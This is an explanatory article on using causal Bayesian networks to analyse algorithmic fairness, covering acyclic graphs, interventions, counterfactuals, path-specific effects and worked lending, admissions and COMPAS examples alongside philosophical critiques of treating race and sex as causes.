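# Causal Bayesian networks for fairness and their requirement to be directed acyclic graphs

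## What is a causal Bayesian network?

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram in which points represent variables and arrows run from direct causes to their effects. Each variable also has a table or formula that gives the probability of each of its values, given the values of its direct causes. Epidemiologists, economists and social scientists use these networks to work out what would happen if someone changed a process they have only observed. Researchers in algorithmic fairness use them to trace how a protected attribute influences a decision. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which unequal treatment is legally or morally suspect.

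In lending, for example, an applicant's group membership has affected their schooling, work and family's savings, and through these their creditworthiness. Lenders can't see creditworthiness directly, so they decide whether to grant a loan based on the applicant's credit record, which includes income figures, old debts and late payments. The borrower then repays or defaults, and by the next year that outcome is part of the credit record the next lender reads.

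If approval rates differ between two groups, an analyst can use the network to ask how much of the gap comes from lenders treating equal records differently and how much from records that were already unequal. Approval rates alone cannot separate these causes, and the law often treats them differently. However, the network cannot include an arrow from repayment back to the credit record, because that arrow would close a loop, and a causal Bayesian network may not contain loops. Lam (2024), in *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness*, draws the lending process both as a block diagram with the feedback and as a causal Bayesian network without it.

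### Arrows and probabilities

The points in the diagram are called nodes. Lam's network has five: the protected attribute A, a mediator W (here creditworthiness), the data X (here the credit record), the decision D and the outcome Y. A mediator is a variable on a causal path from A to the decision or outcome. The arrows are A → W, W → X, X → D, W → Y and D → Y. If the lender also looks at group membership, the network has the additional arrow A → D.

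An arrow from W to X makes W a parent of X. A path is any chain of nodes joined by arrows, whichever way the arrows point. A directed path follows the direction of the arrows, as in A → W → X → D. The descendants of a node are all the nodes reachable from it by a directed path, so W, X, D and Y are all descendants of A. A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes joined by arrows in which no directed path returns to its start.

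Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables are in the graph. If "missed payments" is added between creditworthiness (W) and the credit record (X), W may no longer be a parent of X. Pearl (2009) points out in *Causal inference in statistics* that missing arrows matter more than the ones drawn, because an arrow only allows for a direct influence, which may be tiny, whereas a missing arrow is a claim that there is none. Lam's graph has no arrow from A to Y, so anyone who draws it that way is making a substantial assumption about a society, that group membership affects repayment only through creditworthiness and the lender's decision.

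The probabilities enter through a single formula, the factorisation:

p(x1, ..., xn) = product over i of p(xi | parents of xi)

For the lending variables it reads

p(a, w, x, d, y) = p(a) · p(w | a) · p(x | w) · p(d | x) · p(y | w, d)

Without the graph, probability theory gives a longer product. With the variables in the order A, W, X, D, Y, the joint probability always equals p(a) · p(w | a) · p(x | a, w) · p(d | a, w, x) · p(y | a, w, x, d). The graph justifies the shorter product. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains that the variables can be listed with causes before effects because the graph has no loops, and that once a variable's parents are known, the other earlier variables don't help predict it. If all five variables are yes-or-no, the longer product needs 31 separate numbers and the shorter one needs 11.

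For the formula to hold, Pearl requires the unobserved factors behind different variables to be independent of one another. For example, a local recession could damage credit records and also make repayment harder, whatever the borrower's creditworthiness. The formula would then fail unless the recession were included as its own node.

### Open and blocked paths

Two variables can be associated even though neither causes the other. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a woman has an occasional potassium deficiency (K), which makes her eat bananas (B) and also gives her migraines (M). The graph is B ← K → M, and K is called a confounder because it is a common cause of B and M. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and has a migraine with probability 0.9; on other days each has probability 0.1. She therefore has a migraine on about 65%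 of the days she eats a banana and only about 12% of the days she doesn't, even though bananas don't cause her migraines. The association disappears among days with the deficiency, and also among days without it, because holding K fixed blocks the path between B and M.

A collider, by contrast, is a node where two arrows of a path meet head to head, and it blocks the path until we condition on it. Pearl illustrates this with two independent coin flips. Once a witness testifies that at least one coin landed tails, learning that the first landed heads tells us that the second landed tails.

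A collider can lead a model to make unfair predictions. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, imagine a music degree with a test at entry and another at the end. Musical aptitude M raises both scores. Examiners at entry mark women down, so gender A also affects the entry score X. The only path from gender to the final score Y is A → X ← M → Y, which is blocked by the collider at X, so women and men do equally well on the final test. Yet a model that predicts the final score from the entry score alone will underrate women, because a woman has greater aptitude than a man with the same entry score. If X = αA + βM and Y = γM, the best linear predictor from both X and A is (γ/β)(X − αA), which equals γM. The model needs gender as an input to correct for the examiners' bias. Withholding the protected attribute, a policy called "fairness through unawareness",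 therefore makes the predictions less fair in this case.

A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider that is in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. When Z blocks every path between two variables, they are independent given Z. In the five-arrow lending graph, W blocks every path from A to Y, so among equally creditworthy people, group membership gives no further information about repayment. This no longer holds if the arrow A → D is added, because the path A → D → Y does not pass through W.

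### Observing and intervening

Seeing the woman eat a banana is evidence about her potassium, but handing her one is not. An intervention sets a variable, or replaces the rule that determines it, while leaving the other mechanisms alone. Setting a variable deletes every arrow into its node and removes that node's factor from the factorisation. Pearl writes this operation as do(x). With the arrow from K to B deleted, the chance of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, whether or not she eats a banana.

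Now let a lender consider approving everybody. The arrow X → D goes, and

p(a, w, x, y | do(D = approve)) = p(a) · p(w | a) · p(x | w) · p(y | w, D = approve)

The lender cannot compute this directly, since nobody has measured W. The back-door adjustment gets round the problem. A back-door path is a path between cause and effect that starts with an arrow into the cause; the lending graph has one, D ← X ← W → Y. Suppose a set of variables Z contains no descendant of the cause and blocks every back-door path. Then

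p(y | do(d)) = sum over z of p(y | d, z) · p(z)

Here the credit record X can serve as Z, because X is the only parent of D, and Pearl shows that in a graph of this kind it is always enough to adjust for the parents of the variable under intervention. Suppose half of the applicants have good records and half have poor ones, and the lender approves 90% of the first group and 20% of the second. Among those who get loans, 95% of people with good records repay, as do 70% of people with poor ones. About 90% of all borrowers therefore repay. If the lender had approved everyone, the repayment rate would be 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 82.5%. The formula gives this rate without a measurement of creditworthiness.

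This answer depends on the graph being correct. If loan officers also act on an impression from the interview, and that impression tracks creditworthiness in ways the record does not, another back-door path stays open and 82.5% is wrong. Measuring and adjusting for more variables does not always fix this, because some of them may be colliders. In *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) describe their subject as the science of understanding the consequences of interventions, and note that it requires assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis. In this example, loan data that omit the interview would not show the analyst that the extra path exists.

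### Counterfactuals

A rejected loan applicant may want to know whether the lender would have approved them had they belonged to the other group. This is a counterfactual question, which repayment rates under a new policy can't answer. It requires a structural causal model, a set of equations giving each variable as a function of its direct causes and of unobserved factors, usually written U. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) follow Pearl in dividing the calculation into three steps. The first is to infer the unobserved factors from what is known about the person, the second is to change the variable in question, and the third is to recompute everything downstream while holding the unobserved factors fixed.

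Suppose, again with invented numbers, that W = 600 − 40A + U_W and X = W + U_X, and that the lender approves any score X of 620 or more. The lender refuses an applicant from group A = 1 who has a score of 590. Under these equations, the applicant's unobserved factors, U_W and U_X, must add up to 30. If A were 0 and these factors stayed the same, the score would be 630 and the lender would approve the loan.

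A counterfactual differs from a plain intervention in the order of its steps. The evidence about the applicant comes from the actual world, where nobody changed anything, so the analyst has to take it into account before making the change.

Equations are a lot to assume, but a graph with probabilities often cannot replace them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example from injury law. Lung cancer develops in 11% of people exposed to asbestos and 6% of similar people who were not exposed. Ted was exposed and has lung cancer, and the question is whether he would have avoided it without the exposure. If 6% of people fall ill regardless and exposure causes cancer in another 5%, the probability that he would have avoided it is 5 in 11, or about 45%. But the same figures also fit a population in which exposure causes cancer in 11% and prevents it in a different 6%, and then he would certainly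 have avoided it. American civil courts ask whether the exposure more probably than not caused the harm, and the two populations give different answers. An individual complaint of discrimination has the same form and can have the same problem.

### Three criteria that use no graph

Most fairness tests treat the decision as a forecast of the outcome and compare rates between groups, without using a causal graph. Demographic parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate, so that the decision D is independent of the group A. Equal error rates hold when the decision is independent of group among people with the same actual outcome, so that false positive and false negative rates match across groups. Calibration holds when the outcome is equally common in every group among people who receive the same forecast. Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for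 Fairness in Machine Learning*, report that no two of the three can hold together except in very special cases, such as when the outcome is equally common in all groups overall.

The conflict appears in data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In the figures Chiappa and Isaac give for Broward County, Florida, the tool rated 58% of black defendants and 33% of white defendants as medium or high risk, so demographic parity fails. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had received that rating. Within each risk category, however, black and white defendants reoffended at about the same rate. The news organisation ProPublica criticised the tool's error rates, while its maker, Equivant, defended its calibration.

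Both sides' figures were correct. Chiappa and Isaac object that both criteria take the recorded link between race and reoffending as given, when part of that link may come from where the police patrol. Comparing rates cannot reveal this, because it depends on how the records were made.

### Origins

The arrows in causal Bayesian networks were introduced before the probabilities. In 1921, the geneticist Sewall Wright began pairing linear equations with path diagrams, which use arrows to show the direction of causation. An equation for a symptom in terms of a disease can be rearranged so that the symptom seems to produce the disease, but an arrow from disease to symptom can't be reversed this way. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the rules for reading independence off a graph in 1988, the back-door criterion in 1993 and a general treatment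 of interventions in 1995.

Pearl's 2009 survey gives, as one example of a causal question, whether data can prove an employer guilty of hiring discrimination. Machine-learning researchers took up the idea in earnest around 2017. That year, Kusner and colleagues presented their work as the first explicitly causal approach to fairness, while acknowledging that another group had independently developed a different causal approach. Two years later Chiappa and Isaac, then at DeepMind, described unfairness in a dataset as the presence of an unfair causal path, which one can measure separately from the fair ones. Their plain-language companion piece, *Causal Bayesian Networks* (2019), notes that one difficulty with the method is finding a network that accurately describes how the data arose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still lists defining the graph as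 a common limitation.

Fairness research has also kept the requirement that graphs have no loops. Tang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that, to the best of their knowledge, the fairness literature considered only acyclic models, even in work on change over time. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) also assumes an acyclic model of borrowers.

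## How are protected attributes, mediators, data and decisions represented?

Lam uses the same graph, A → W → X → D → Y with an additional arrow W → Y, for credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and the review of research papers. Only the meanings of the nodes change. In both the credit and employment graphs, the protected attribute A may be race or gender. For credit, W is creditworthiness, X is the credit record, D is the loan decision and Y is repayment or default. For employment, W is the applicant's qualifications, X is their experience and education, D is the résumé screening and Y is whether the person leaves the job (turnover).

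### From the attribute to the data

The arrow A → W represents every way that group membership (A) affects creditworthiness (W), and an analyst can draw it without taking a position on whether those ways are just.

Lam draws W as a white node to mark it as unobserved. Like lenders, employers have to infer it, and they use degrees and years of experience. Keeping W separate from X matters because W has an arrow to the outcome and X does not. For example, deleting a late payment from someone's file might lead the lender to approve a loan it would otherwise have refused, but it would not make the borrower better able to repay.

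Lam also limits X to direct measures of W, which excludes zip codes. American lenders used zip codes as a stand-in for race when they refused loans. If group membership affects both where people live and how creditworthy they are, the graph contains the path zip code ← A → W → Y. The zip code then predicts default even if where people live doesn't affect their ability to repay. A lender who drops race from the model but keeps the zip code still partly sorts applicants by race.

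Lam's graph has no arrow A → X, so it leaves out biased measurement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit bureau counts mortgage payments but ignores rent, and that members of group A = 1 rent more often. Their scores are on average 30 points too low: X = W − 30A + U_X, where W is creditworthiness and U_X is random error that averages zero. The lender approves scores of 620 or more. If two applicants both have a creditworthiness of 630, the one from group 0 will score 630 on average and the one from group 1 will score 600. The lender will tend to reject the applicant from group 1 without looking at group membership.

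An arrow A → D means that the decision-maker uses the attribute directly, but it does not show which group this favours. A lender could use the attribute to penalise a group or to correct the mismeasurement. Adding 30 points to every score in group 1 cancels the 30-point error, so equally creditworthy applicants have the same chance of a loan. The music school's biased entry test needed the same kind of correction.

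Omitting the arrow from A to Y is harder to defend in the employment example. If women leave a firm because their colleagues treat them badly, gender affects turnover even among equally qualified staff, so the graph needs that arrow.

### Four ways to decide, eight verdicts

Lam borrows from psychology the idea that people attribute a bad result to something either internal or external to the person. When a student fails an exam, an observer may blame the student's laziness or the professor's teaching. Similarly, people may attribute a gap in creditworthiness between two groups to the groups' own conduct or to their circumstances. Those who choose the external explanation regard W, and the data that measure it, as biased.

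Each way of deciding then has two names, depending on which explanation the observer accepts.

| How the lender decides | Fair, to someone who believes that | Discriminatory, to someone who believes that |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the data and ignores A | the data are unbiased ("unawareness") | the data are biased against the disadvantaged group ("covert discrimination") |
| Uses the data, and A in the disadvantaged group's favour | the data are biased against that group ("affirmative action") | the data are unbiased ("reverse discrimination") |
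| Uses the data, and A against the disadvantaged group | the data are biased in that group's favour ("supremacism") | the data are unbiased ("overt discrimination") |
| Ignores both the data and A | the data are biased against the disadvantaged group ("lottery") | a lottery favours that group ("no" discrimination, in Lam's quotation marks) |

The graphs for unawareness and covert discrimination have the same arrows and probabilities, so loan records cannot show which graph is right. Lam distinguishes them by colouring unbiased variables black and biased ones red.

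Part of the disagreement is still factual. An analyst could replace A → W with a longer chain, such as one through mortgage refusals in the parents' generation, and look for evidence of each link. Whether today's lender should make up for those refusals would still be a moral question. Chiappa and Isaac separate these issues more finely in an example about college admissions, where women apply more often to departments that reject more people. They suggest that if social discouragement steers women away from the other departments, the resulting gap could be fair with respect to the college's responsibility but unfair with respect to society's. If the college had cut admissions in the departments women prefer, the unfairness would lie in the arrow from department to admission.

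Lam also places the four notions of fairness on a political spectrum, calling the lottery far-left, affirmative action left-wing, unawareness right-wing and supremacism far-right. These labels are Lam's own. The paper cites political books by writers including Thomas Sowell and Ibram X. Kendi, but does not test the labels against what voters or legislators believe. Someone could blame past discrimination for the gap and still want lenders to ignore race because they object on principle to any official use of it.

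Lam formalizes the left-wing position as demographic parity, which means that decisions are independent of group. The right-wing position requires this independence only among people with the same W. Nobody can check this second criterion directly, because W is unobserved. In the credit-bureau example, a lender who ignores group membership violates the second criterion, and one who adds 30 points to the scores of group 1 satisfies it. Lam equates unawareness with equal treatment of equally creditworthy people, and this therefore depends on there being no arrow A → X.

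American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy falls harder on one group. Lam assigns overt and reverse discrimination to disparate treatment, because both use A → D, and covert and "no" discrimination to disparate impact. A disparate impact case has three steps. The first is to establish that the policy harms a group disproportionately. The second is to determine whether the business needs the policy, and in Lam's graph a lender would argue that it does because the data X have a causal relationship to creditworthiness. The third is to search for a less discriminatory alternative.

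### The standard fairness model

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) presents a more widely applicable template, the standard fairness model, which sorts variables into four groups: the protected attribute, confounders, mediators and the outcome. This model is meant to be easier to construct than a full causal diagram, because the analyst can put several variables in one group without settling how they affect one another.

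In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) apply the template to COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Race is the attribute A, birthplace is the confounder Z, the prior criminal record is the mediator W, and the risk score is the outcome Y. Race affects the record because judges may punish some defendants more severely than others for the same act. Birthplace has an arrow into race, which Rho and colleagues attribute to historical segregation. Race, birthplace and the prior record may all affect the score.

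Lam's graph has no confounder, and its mediator is unobservable. The mediators in the COMPAS example are entries in a file, which Lam would call data. This makes the standard model easier to apply, but it also merges two possible causes that Lam's notation can separate. If black defendants have longer records, their conduct may have differed, or courts may have treated the same conduct differently. The standard model represents both possibilities with a single arrow from race to record.

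Researchers disagree about how to treat an association that a confounder creates between a protected attribute and a decision. Chiappa and Isaac imagine an employer who hires on educational background E, which also influences applicants' religious belief A, so the graph is A ← E → Y, where Y is the hiring decision. Hiring rates differ by religion only because education affects both belief and hiring, and Chiappa and Isaac conclude that back-door paths like this one "are not problematic". Rho and colleagues count association through a confounder as a "spurious effect" and report it alongside the direct and indirect effects. In their COMPAS analysis, the effect they find for race is spurious in this sense, and it raises the scores of African-American defendants.

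Which view is right depends on the complaint. If the complaint is that the employer acted on religion, Chiappa and Isaac's employer is innocent. But a disparate impact complaint does not require religion to cause anything. If the job doesn't need much education, the policy still shuts out members of one religion for no business reason, whichever way the arrow between education and belief points.

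The direction of that arrow can also be hard to determine. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* notes that the classification of socioeconomic position may depend on when researchers measure it. A family's position at a child's birth may be a confounder of race, because earlier social history shaped both, whereas the child's own position in adulthood is usually a mediator. An analyst who misclassifies income would report an indirect effect as a spurious one, or the reverse.

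### Predictions, decisions and outcomes

Y is a risk score in Rho and colleagues' graph but reoffending in Chiappa and Isaac's. In the first graph, an arrow from race to Y therefore concerns how the scoring tool treats defendants, while in the second it concerns what happens to them afterwards.

A single letter can hide several distinct steps in a COMPAS case. The tool produces a score from 1 to 10, which officials see as low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). Treating medium and high scores as a forecast of reoffending gives a prediction. A judge then makes a decision, which may differ from the prediction. The outcome is what the defendant does next, but researchers know about it only through arrests and convictions, which depend partly on where the police patrol. The recorded outcome is therefore also a measurement, and it can be biased like any other data.

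Lam puts the predictive model inside the decision node, which suits a lender whose software approves loans automatically. In a courtroom, that node would not separate the judge's decision from the model's prediction. In lending, the arrow D → Y from decision to outcome is partly a matter of definition, because a person who never receives a loan cannot default on it. The lender's records also contain no repayment outcome for the people it turned away.

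Deploying a new model means replacing the rule at the decision node. Creager, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems*, call this a policy intervention. Unlike approving everyone, it keeps the inputs the new rule uses and changes only how the decision follows from them. If π(d | x, a) is the new rule, the lending factorisation becomes

p(a) · p(w | a) · p(x | w) · π(d | x, a) · p(y | w, d)

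The rule may ignore A, or it may add an arrow A → D, for example by setting a different score threshold for each group.

The lender in the earlier example approved 90% of applicants with good records and 20% of those with poor ones. Each group made up half of the applicants, and 95% of borrowers with good records repaid, compared with 70% of those with poor ones. A proposed rule would approve everyone with a good record and 40% of those with a poor one. The lender would then make loans to 70% of applicants, up from 55%, and the share of borrowers who repay would be (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70) / 0.7, or about 88%, down from about 90%. Such estimates from past data matter for fairness because, as Creager and colleagues note, ethical or practical reasons often prevent anyone from testing a new rule on real people. The lender can make this estimate only because the old rule approved some applicants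 with poor records, which provided the data for their 70% repayment rate.

It also relies on everything else staying the same, including how applicants with a given record behave once they have a loan. Modularity is the general assumption that one can change one mechanism in the graph without disturbing the others. It is plausible enough for a lender's software, but some philosophers and social scientists deny that it holds for race and sex.

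### Are race and sex separable causes?

*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) begins with graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Pearl's graph has arrows from sex to department, from department to admission and from sex to admission. An analyst holds the department fixed to find the direct effect of sex.

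Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that this treats sex as a trait that exists before the social patterns it causes. They argue that many of these patterns are constitutive of sex, meaning that they are part of what sex is as a social category. Causes come before their effects, whereas constitutive features make something what it is at a given moment, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule. Removing a hydrogen atom leaves a hydroxide ion, whose behaviour reveals little about water.

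They illustrate the point with religion. Suppose a graph has arrows from "Catholic" to Sunday Mass, belief in the Pope's infallibility and other practices. An intervention could switch all Catholics from Sunday Mass to Saturday services at a Jewish temple. They find it absurd that, under modularity, "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. They think an analyst makes the same mistake by imagining a world where men and women apply to mathematics departments equally often but "sex" means what it means now.

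They also argue that the "direct effect" of sex gets its moral importance from the ways sex already shapes people's education, careers and standing, which the graph separates from it as "indirect effects". Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This would be irrational and unkind, but it would lack the particular wrong of sex discrimination, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes.

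This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the direct arrow as the whole of discrimination, but it is less clear how many other arrows it removes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann claim only that many of the supposed effects of sex are constitutive, and they offer no test for telling which. The gender pattern of applications to mathematics may be part of what sex means in a society, but an individual's missed credit-card payment looks like an ordinary effect of ordinary causes. They would still use diagrams, but propose a separate kind that shows which social facts make up a category. They would use it to ask how the category's meaning would change if those facts changed.

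Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related objection to claims about individuals, such as "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission". To assess that claim, one must say what being Latina is. They consider three views of race. If race is a biological trait, one could imagine swapping it, but they regard this view as scientifically outdated. If races do not exist, there is nothing to swap. If race is a product of social history and power, they argue, it can't be changed in one person while everything else about that person stays fixed. They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be tied to the biological view.

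The step from the third position to that conclusion is the weakest. Even if race is a social product, people still assign individuals to racial groups, and we can ask what an admissions officer would have done with Nora's file if the officer had assigned her to a different group. Kusner and colleagues made this reply in 2017, suggesting that experiments can intervene on the perception of race. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that researchers must still say what people perceive. They list ten kinds of assumption that anyone using such counterfactuals should state, including which theory of race they adopt, what they hold fixed, and what is lost when race becomes a variable in a model.

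### Changing what the employer sees

Experiments with fictitious résumés come closest to a clean intervention. Lam cites the best-known one, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, in which employers discriminated against applicants with Black-sounding names whose résumés were identical to those with White-sounding names. The researchers changed the name, not anyone's race, so the node they acted on was the employer's perception of the applicant. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* mentions a similar design in medicine, in which researchers randomly assign a race to fictitious patients and compare the diagnoses or treatments that clinicians choose.

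Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that experimenters can describe a candidate to a decision-maker in different ways and observe the decisions. They criticise the usual interpretation of these experiments, that changing the candidate's name isolates the effect of race from everything employers associate with it. A distinctive name may also suggest a neighbourhood or a social class. This matters less to a rejected applicant than to a theorist, because an applicant rejected for what employers associate with a Black-sounding name has a grievance whether or not race can be separated from those associations.

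Résumé experiments cannot show how group membership affected someone's qualifications before they applied, which is the arrow A → W. For that part of the graph, VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, suggest imagining an intervention on childhood circumstances. If a statistical model finds a racial gap in an adult outcome after adjusting for the family's socioeconomic status in childhood, then under certain conditions that gap estimates how much inequality would remain if the distribution of childhood socioeconomic status were the same across racial groups. As they stress in their rejoinder, *How to Reduce Racial Disparities?* (2014), this interpretation does not require imagining a change to race itself.

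They also describe a more demanding interpretation, in which the "effect of race" is the joint effect of skin colour, the parents' appearance, genetic background and cultural context. This interpretation requires that all of these could be manipulated, at least in theory, and that the analysis adequately controls for confounding.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that asking what would happen if black and white families had equal socioeconomic status reveals whether a practice discriminates in the actual world, where their status is unequal. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to judge a particular employer. But a government deciding whether to spend money on early childhood can use an estimate of the gap that would remain between the two groups if their socioeconomic status were equal.

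### Can anything point into the protected attribute?

Neither Lam's graph nor Creager and colleagues' general model of repeated decisions has an arrow into the protected attribute A. In the latter, A stays fixed while a person's other features change. This convention is mathematically useful because, if A has no parents, there are no back-door paths from A. Then p(d | do(a)) = p(d | a), so the difference in decision rates between groups equals the total effect of A. This equality generally fails if A has a cause that also affects the decision, such as birthplace in Rho and colleagues' graph.

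The convention seems safe from later events for sex assigned at birth and for ancestry, since a loan refusal at 40 cannot change either. Race as other people perceive it is less fixed. Saperstein and Penner (2012), in *Racial Fluidity and Inequality in the United States*, studied it with the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which began following a large sample of young Americans in 1979. At the end of each interview, the interviewer recorded the respondent's race as white, black or other. By 1998 each person had up to 17 of these records, and the analysis covered 12,604 people.

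One in five people in the sample had at least one change in recorded race. Of those 2,588 people, 33% had only one inconsistent record, which might be a recording error, but 30% had five or more. Nearly 6% of the sample changed racial classification from one survey to the next. Interviewers also recorded gender, which changed for only 0.27% of the sample, so careless recording is unlikely to fully explain the changes in race.

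Saperstein and Penner argue that some of the changes followed shifts in social position. People who lost their jobs were more likely to be seen as black afterwards, and people who married were more likely to be seen as white, regardless of their earlier classification. Respondents' own racial identification, recorded in 1979 and 2002, showed similar patterns. In an earlier paper on the same survey, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does incarceration make people black?* (2010), they reported that people who had been incarcerated were more likely to identify and be seen as black. They conclude that race is both an input to and an output of inequality.

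The finding that imprisonment changes a person's recorded race is disputed, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that recorded race varies. Hannon and DeFina (2015), in *Can Incarceration Really Strip People of Racial Privilege?*, argue that only a small part of the analysis, the estimates that compare each person with themselves over time, can address the question. They call those results "extremely fragile". In their own analysis of the survey, being interviewed in jail or prison did not make a respondent more likely to be classified as black. This measure also misses anyone who served a sentence between two interviews. Hannon and DeFina, with a colleague, also criticised the 2012 paper in the *American Journal of Sociology*, as did a second team that included the sociologist Richard Alba. Saperstein and Penner, in *Still Searching for a True Race?*, replied to both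 teams and defended their challenge to the assumption that race is fixed at birth.

If imprisonment changes how people see someone's race, the graph needs an arrow from imprisonment to A. A can have arrows into it, as the one from birthplace shows. But race also affects who goes to prison, so a graph with one node for race and one for imprisonment would have arrows in both directions, forming a loop. An analyst can avoid this by defining A as ancestry, or as race at the first interview, but A would then no longer be the race that a lender perceives twenty years later.

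## How is discrimination measured along the arrows?

Once an analyst has settled what A means and drawn the graph, the next step is to divide A's influence on the decision among the paths it takes. Suppose a lender decides how much to lend each applicant, and the people with A = 1 belong to a disadvantaged group. With invented numbers, and leaving out constants and random errors, the equations are

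W = −10A,  X = W − 4A,  D = 0.5X − 2A

Being in group 1 lowers a person's creditworthiness W by 10 points. The credit record X also understates the creditworthiness of people in group 1 by 4 points, much as the bureau that ignored rent did. The loan D is in thousands of dollars, so the lender offers $500 for each point on the record and subtracts $2,000 if the applicant is in group 1.

In a linear model like this one, the effect along a path is the product of the numbers on its arrows, and the effects of separate paths add up. Chiappa and Isaac derive the rule by substituting each equation into the next.

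| Path | Calculation | Effect on the loan |
|---|---|---|
| A → D (the lender looks at group membership) | −2 | −2 |
| A → X → D (the record is biased) | −4 × 0.5 | −2 |
| A → W → X → D (creditworthiness differs) | −10 × 1 × 0.5 | −5 |
| All paths | | −9 |

On average, then, members of group 1 borrow $9,000 less. People who accept every number in the table can still disagree about how much of this is discrimination, because that depends on which paths they consider unfair. Someone who objects only to the lender's use of group membership will count $2,000 as discrimination. Someone who also objects to the biased record will count $4,000, and someone who blames the gap in creditworthiness on past injustice will count all $9,000.

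### Total, direct, indirect and path-specific effects

The total effect of A is the change in the average decision when A changes and everything downstream responds. The direct effect is the change in the average decision when A changes in the lender's rule but the applicant's record stays as it would have been without the change. The indirect effect is the change when the record responds to the change in A but the lender still treats the applicant as a member of the original group. A path-specific effect is the part of the total effect transmitted along a chosen set of arrows.

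To write these as formulas, let D₁ be the decision when A is set to 1, and let D₁(X₀) be the decision about someone whom the lender treats as a member of group 1 but whose record is the one they would have had in group 0. With E for the average,

total = E[D₁] − E[D₀]

direct = E[D₁(X₀)] − E[D₀]

indirect = E[D₀(X₁)] − E[D₀]

In the lending example X₀ is 0 and X₁ is −14, so the direct effect is −2 and the indirect effect is −7. To isolate the two paths that involve the lender's rule and the biased record, the analyst changes A in the equations for D and X but not in the equation for W:

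path-specific = E[D₁(X₁(W₀))] − E[D₀]

Creditworthiness is then 0, the record is −4 and the loan is −4.

Effects with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose the lender adds $2,000 for group 1 instead of subtracting it. The direct effect is then +$2,000, which offsets the −$2,000 effect through the biased record. An analyst who calls only the direct path unfair will report $2,000 of discrimination in favour of group 1, while one who calls both paths unfair will report none.

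### Admissions, where the parts do not add up

Chiappa and Isaac apply these formulas to their college-admissions example. Gender A affects the department W to which a person applies, both affect the admission decision D, and qualifications also affect D. Nothing in the graph points into gender, so the total effect is simply the gap in admission rates. If the influence of gender on department choice is unfair, the whole gap counts as unfair. If it is fair, only the direct effect does:

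direct = sum over w of p(admit | woman, w) · p(w | man) − p(admit | man)

The first term is the admission rate women would have if they applied to the same departments as men but each department still treated them as it does now.

Suppose one department admits 60% of both men and women, and a more competitive one admits 20% of men and 15% of women. If 70% of men and 30% of women apply to the easier department, the college admits 48% of men and 28.5% of women, a gap of 19.5 percentage points. If women chose departments as men do, their admission rate would be 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 15, or 46.5%, so the direct effect is −1.5 points. The indirect effect is −16 points, since men would have an admission rate of 32% if they chose departments as women do.

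These two effects add up to 17.5 points, not 19.5. The other 2 points belong to neither path alone, and arise because women apply more often to the department that treats them worse. Holding department choice at what women actually chose instead gives a direct effect of 28.5 − 32, or −3.5 points. Chiappa and Isaac give both versions and note that they coincide in linear models. For a complaint by the women who applied, the second version seems better because it counts how many of them the unequal treatment turned away.

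### COMPAS and the recorded outcome

So far the unfair paths have led to a decision. Chiappa and Isaac argue that in the Florida COMPAS data they also lead to the recorded outcome Y, whether a defendant reoffended. They suggest a graph in which race affects Y partly through prior arrests and partly through a direct arrow. The direct arrow represents the influence of race through neighbourhood, which is unobserved. Neighbourhood matters because police concentrate patrols and stops in a small number of areas where many residents are poor or not white.

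According to the records, 52% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. The tool had rated 28% of the black reoffenders and 47.7% of the white reoffenders as low risk. Together with the gap in false positives described earlier, this means both kinds of error favoured white defendants.

The different rates of recorded reoffending explain why no adjustment could have satisfied both ProPublica and the tool's maker. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, t the share of reoffenders whom the tool flags as medium or high risk, and f the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags. Among flagged defendants, the share who reoffend is

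tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

With the figures above, this is about 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants, which is fairly close. If the tool's error rates for white defendants had been the same as those for black defendants, the figure for white defendants would have been about 51%. Equal error rates would therefore have made the same rating mean different things for the two groups.

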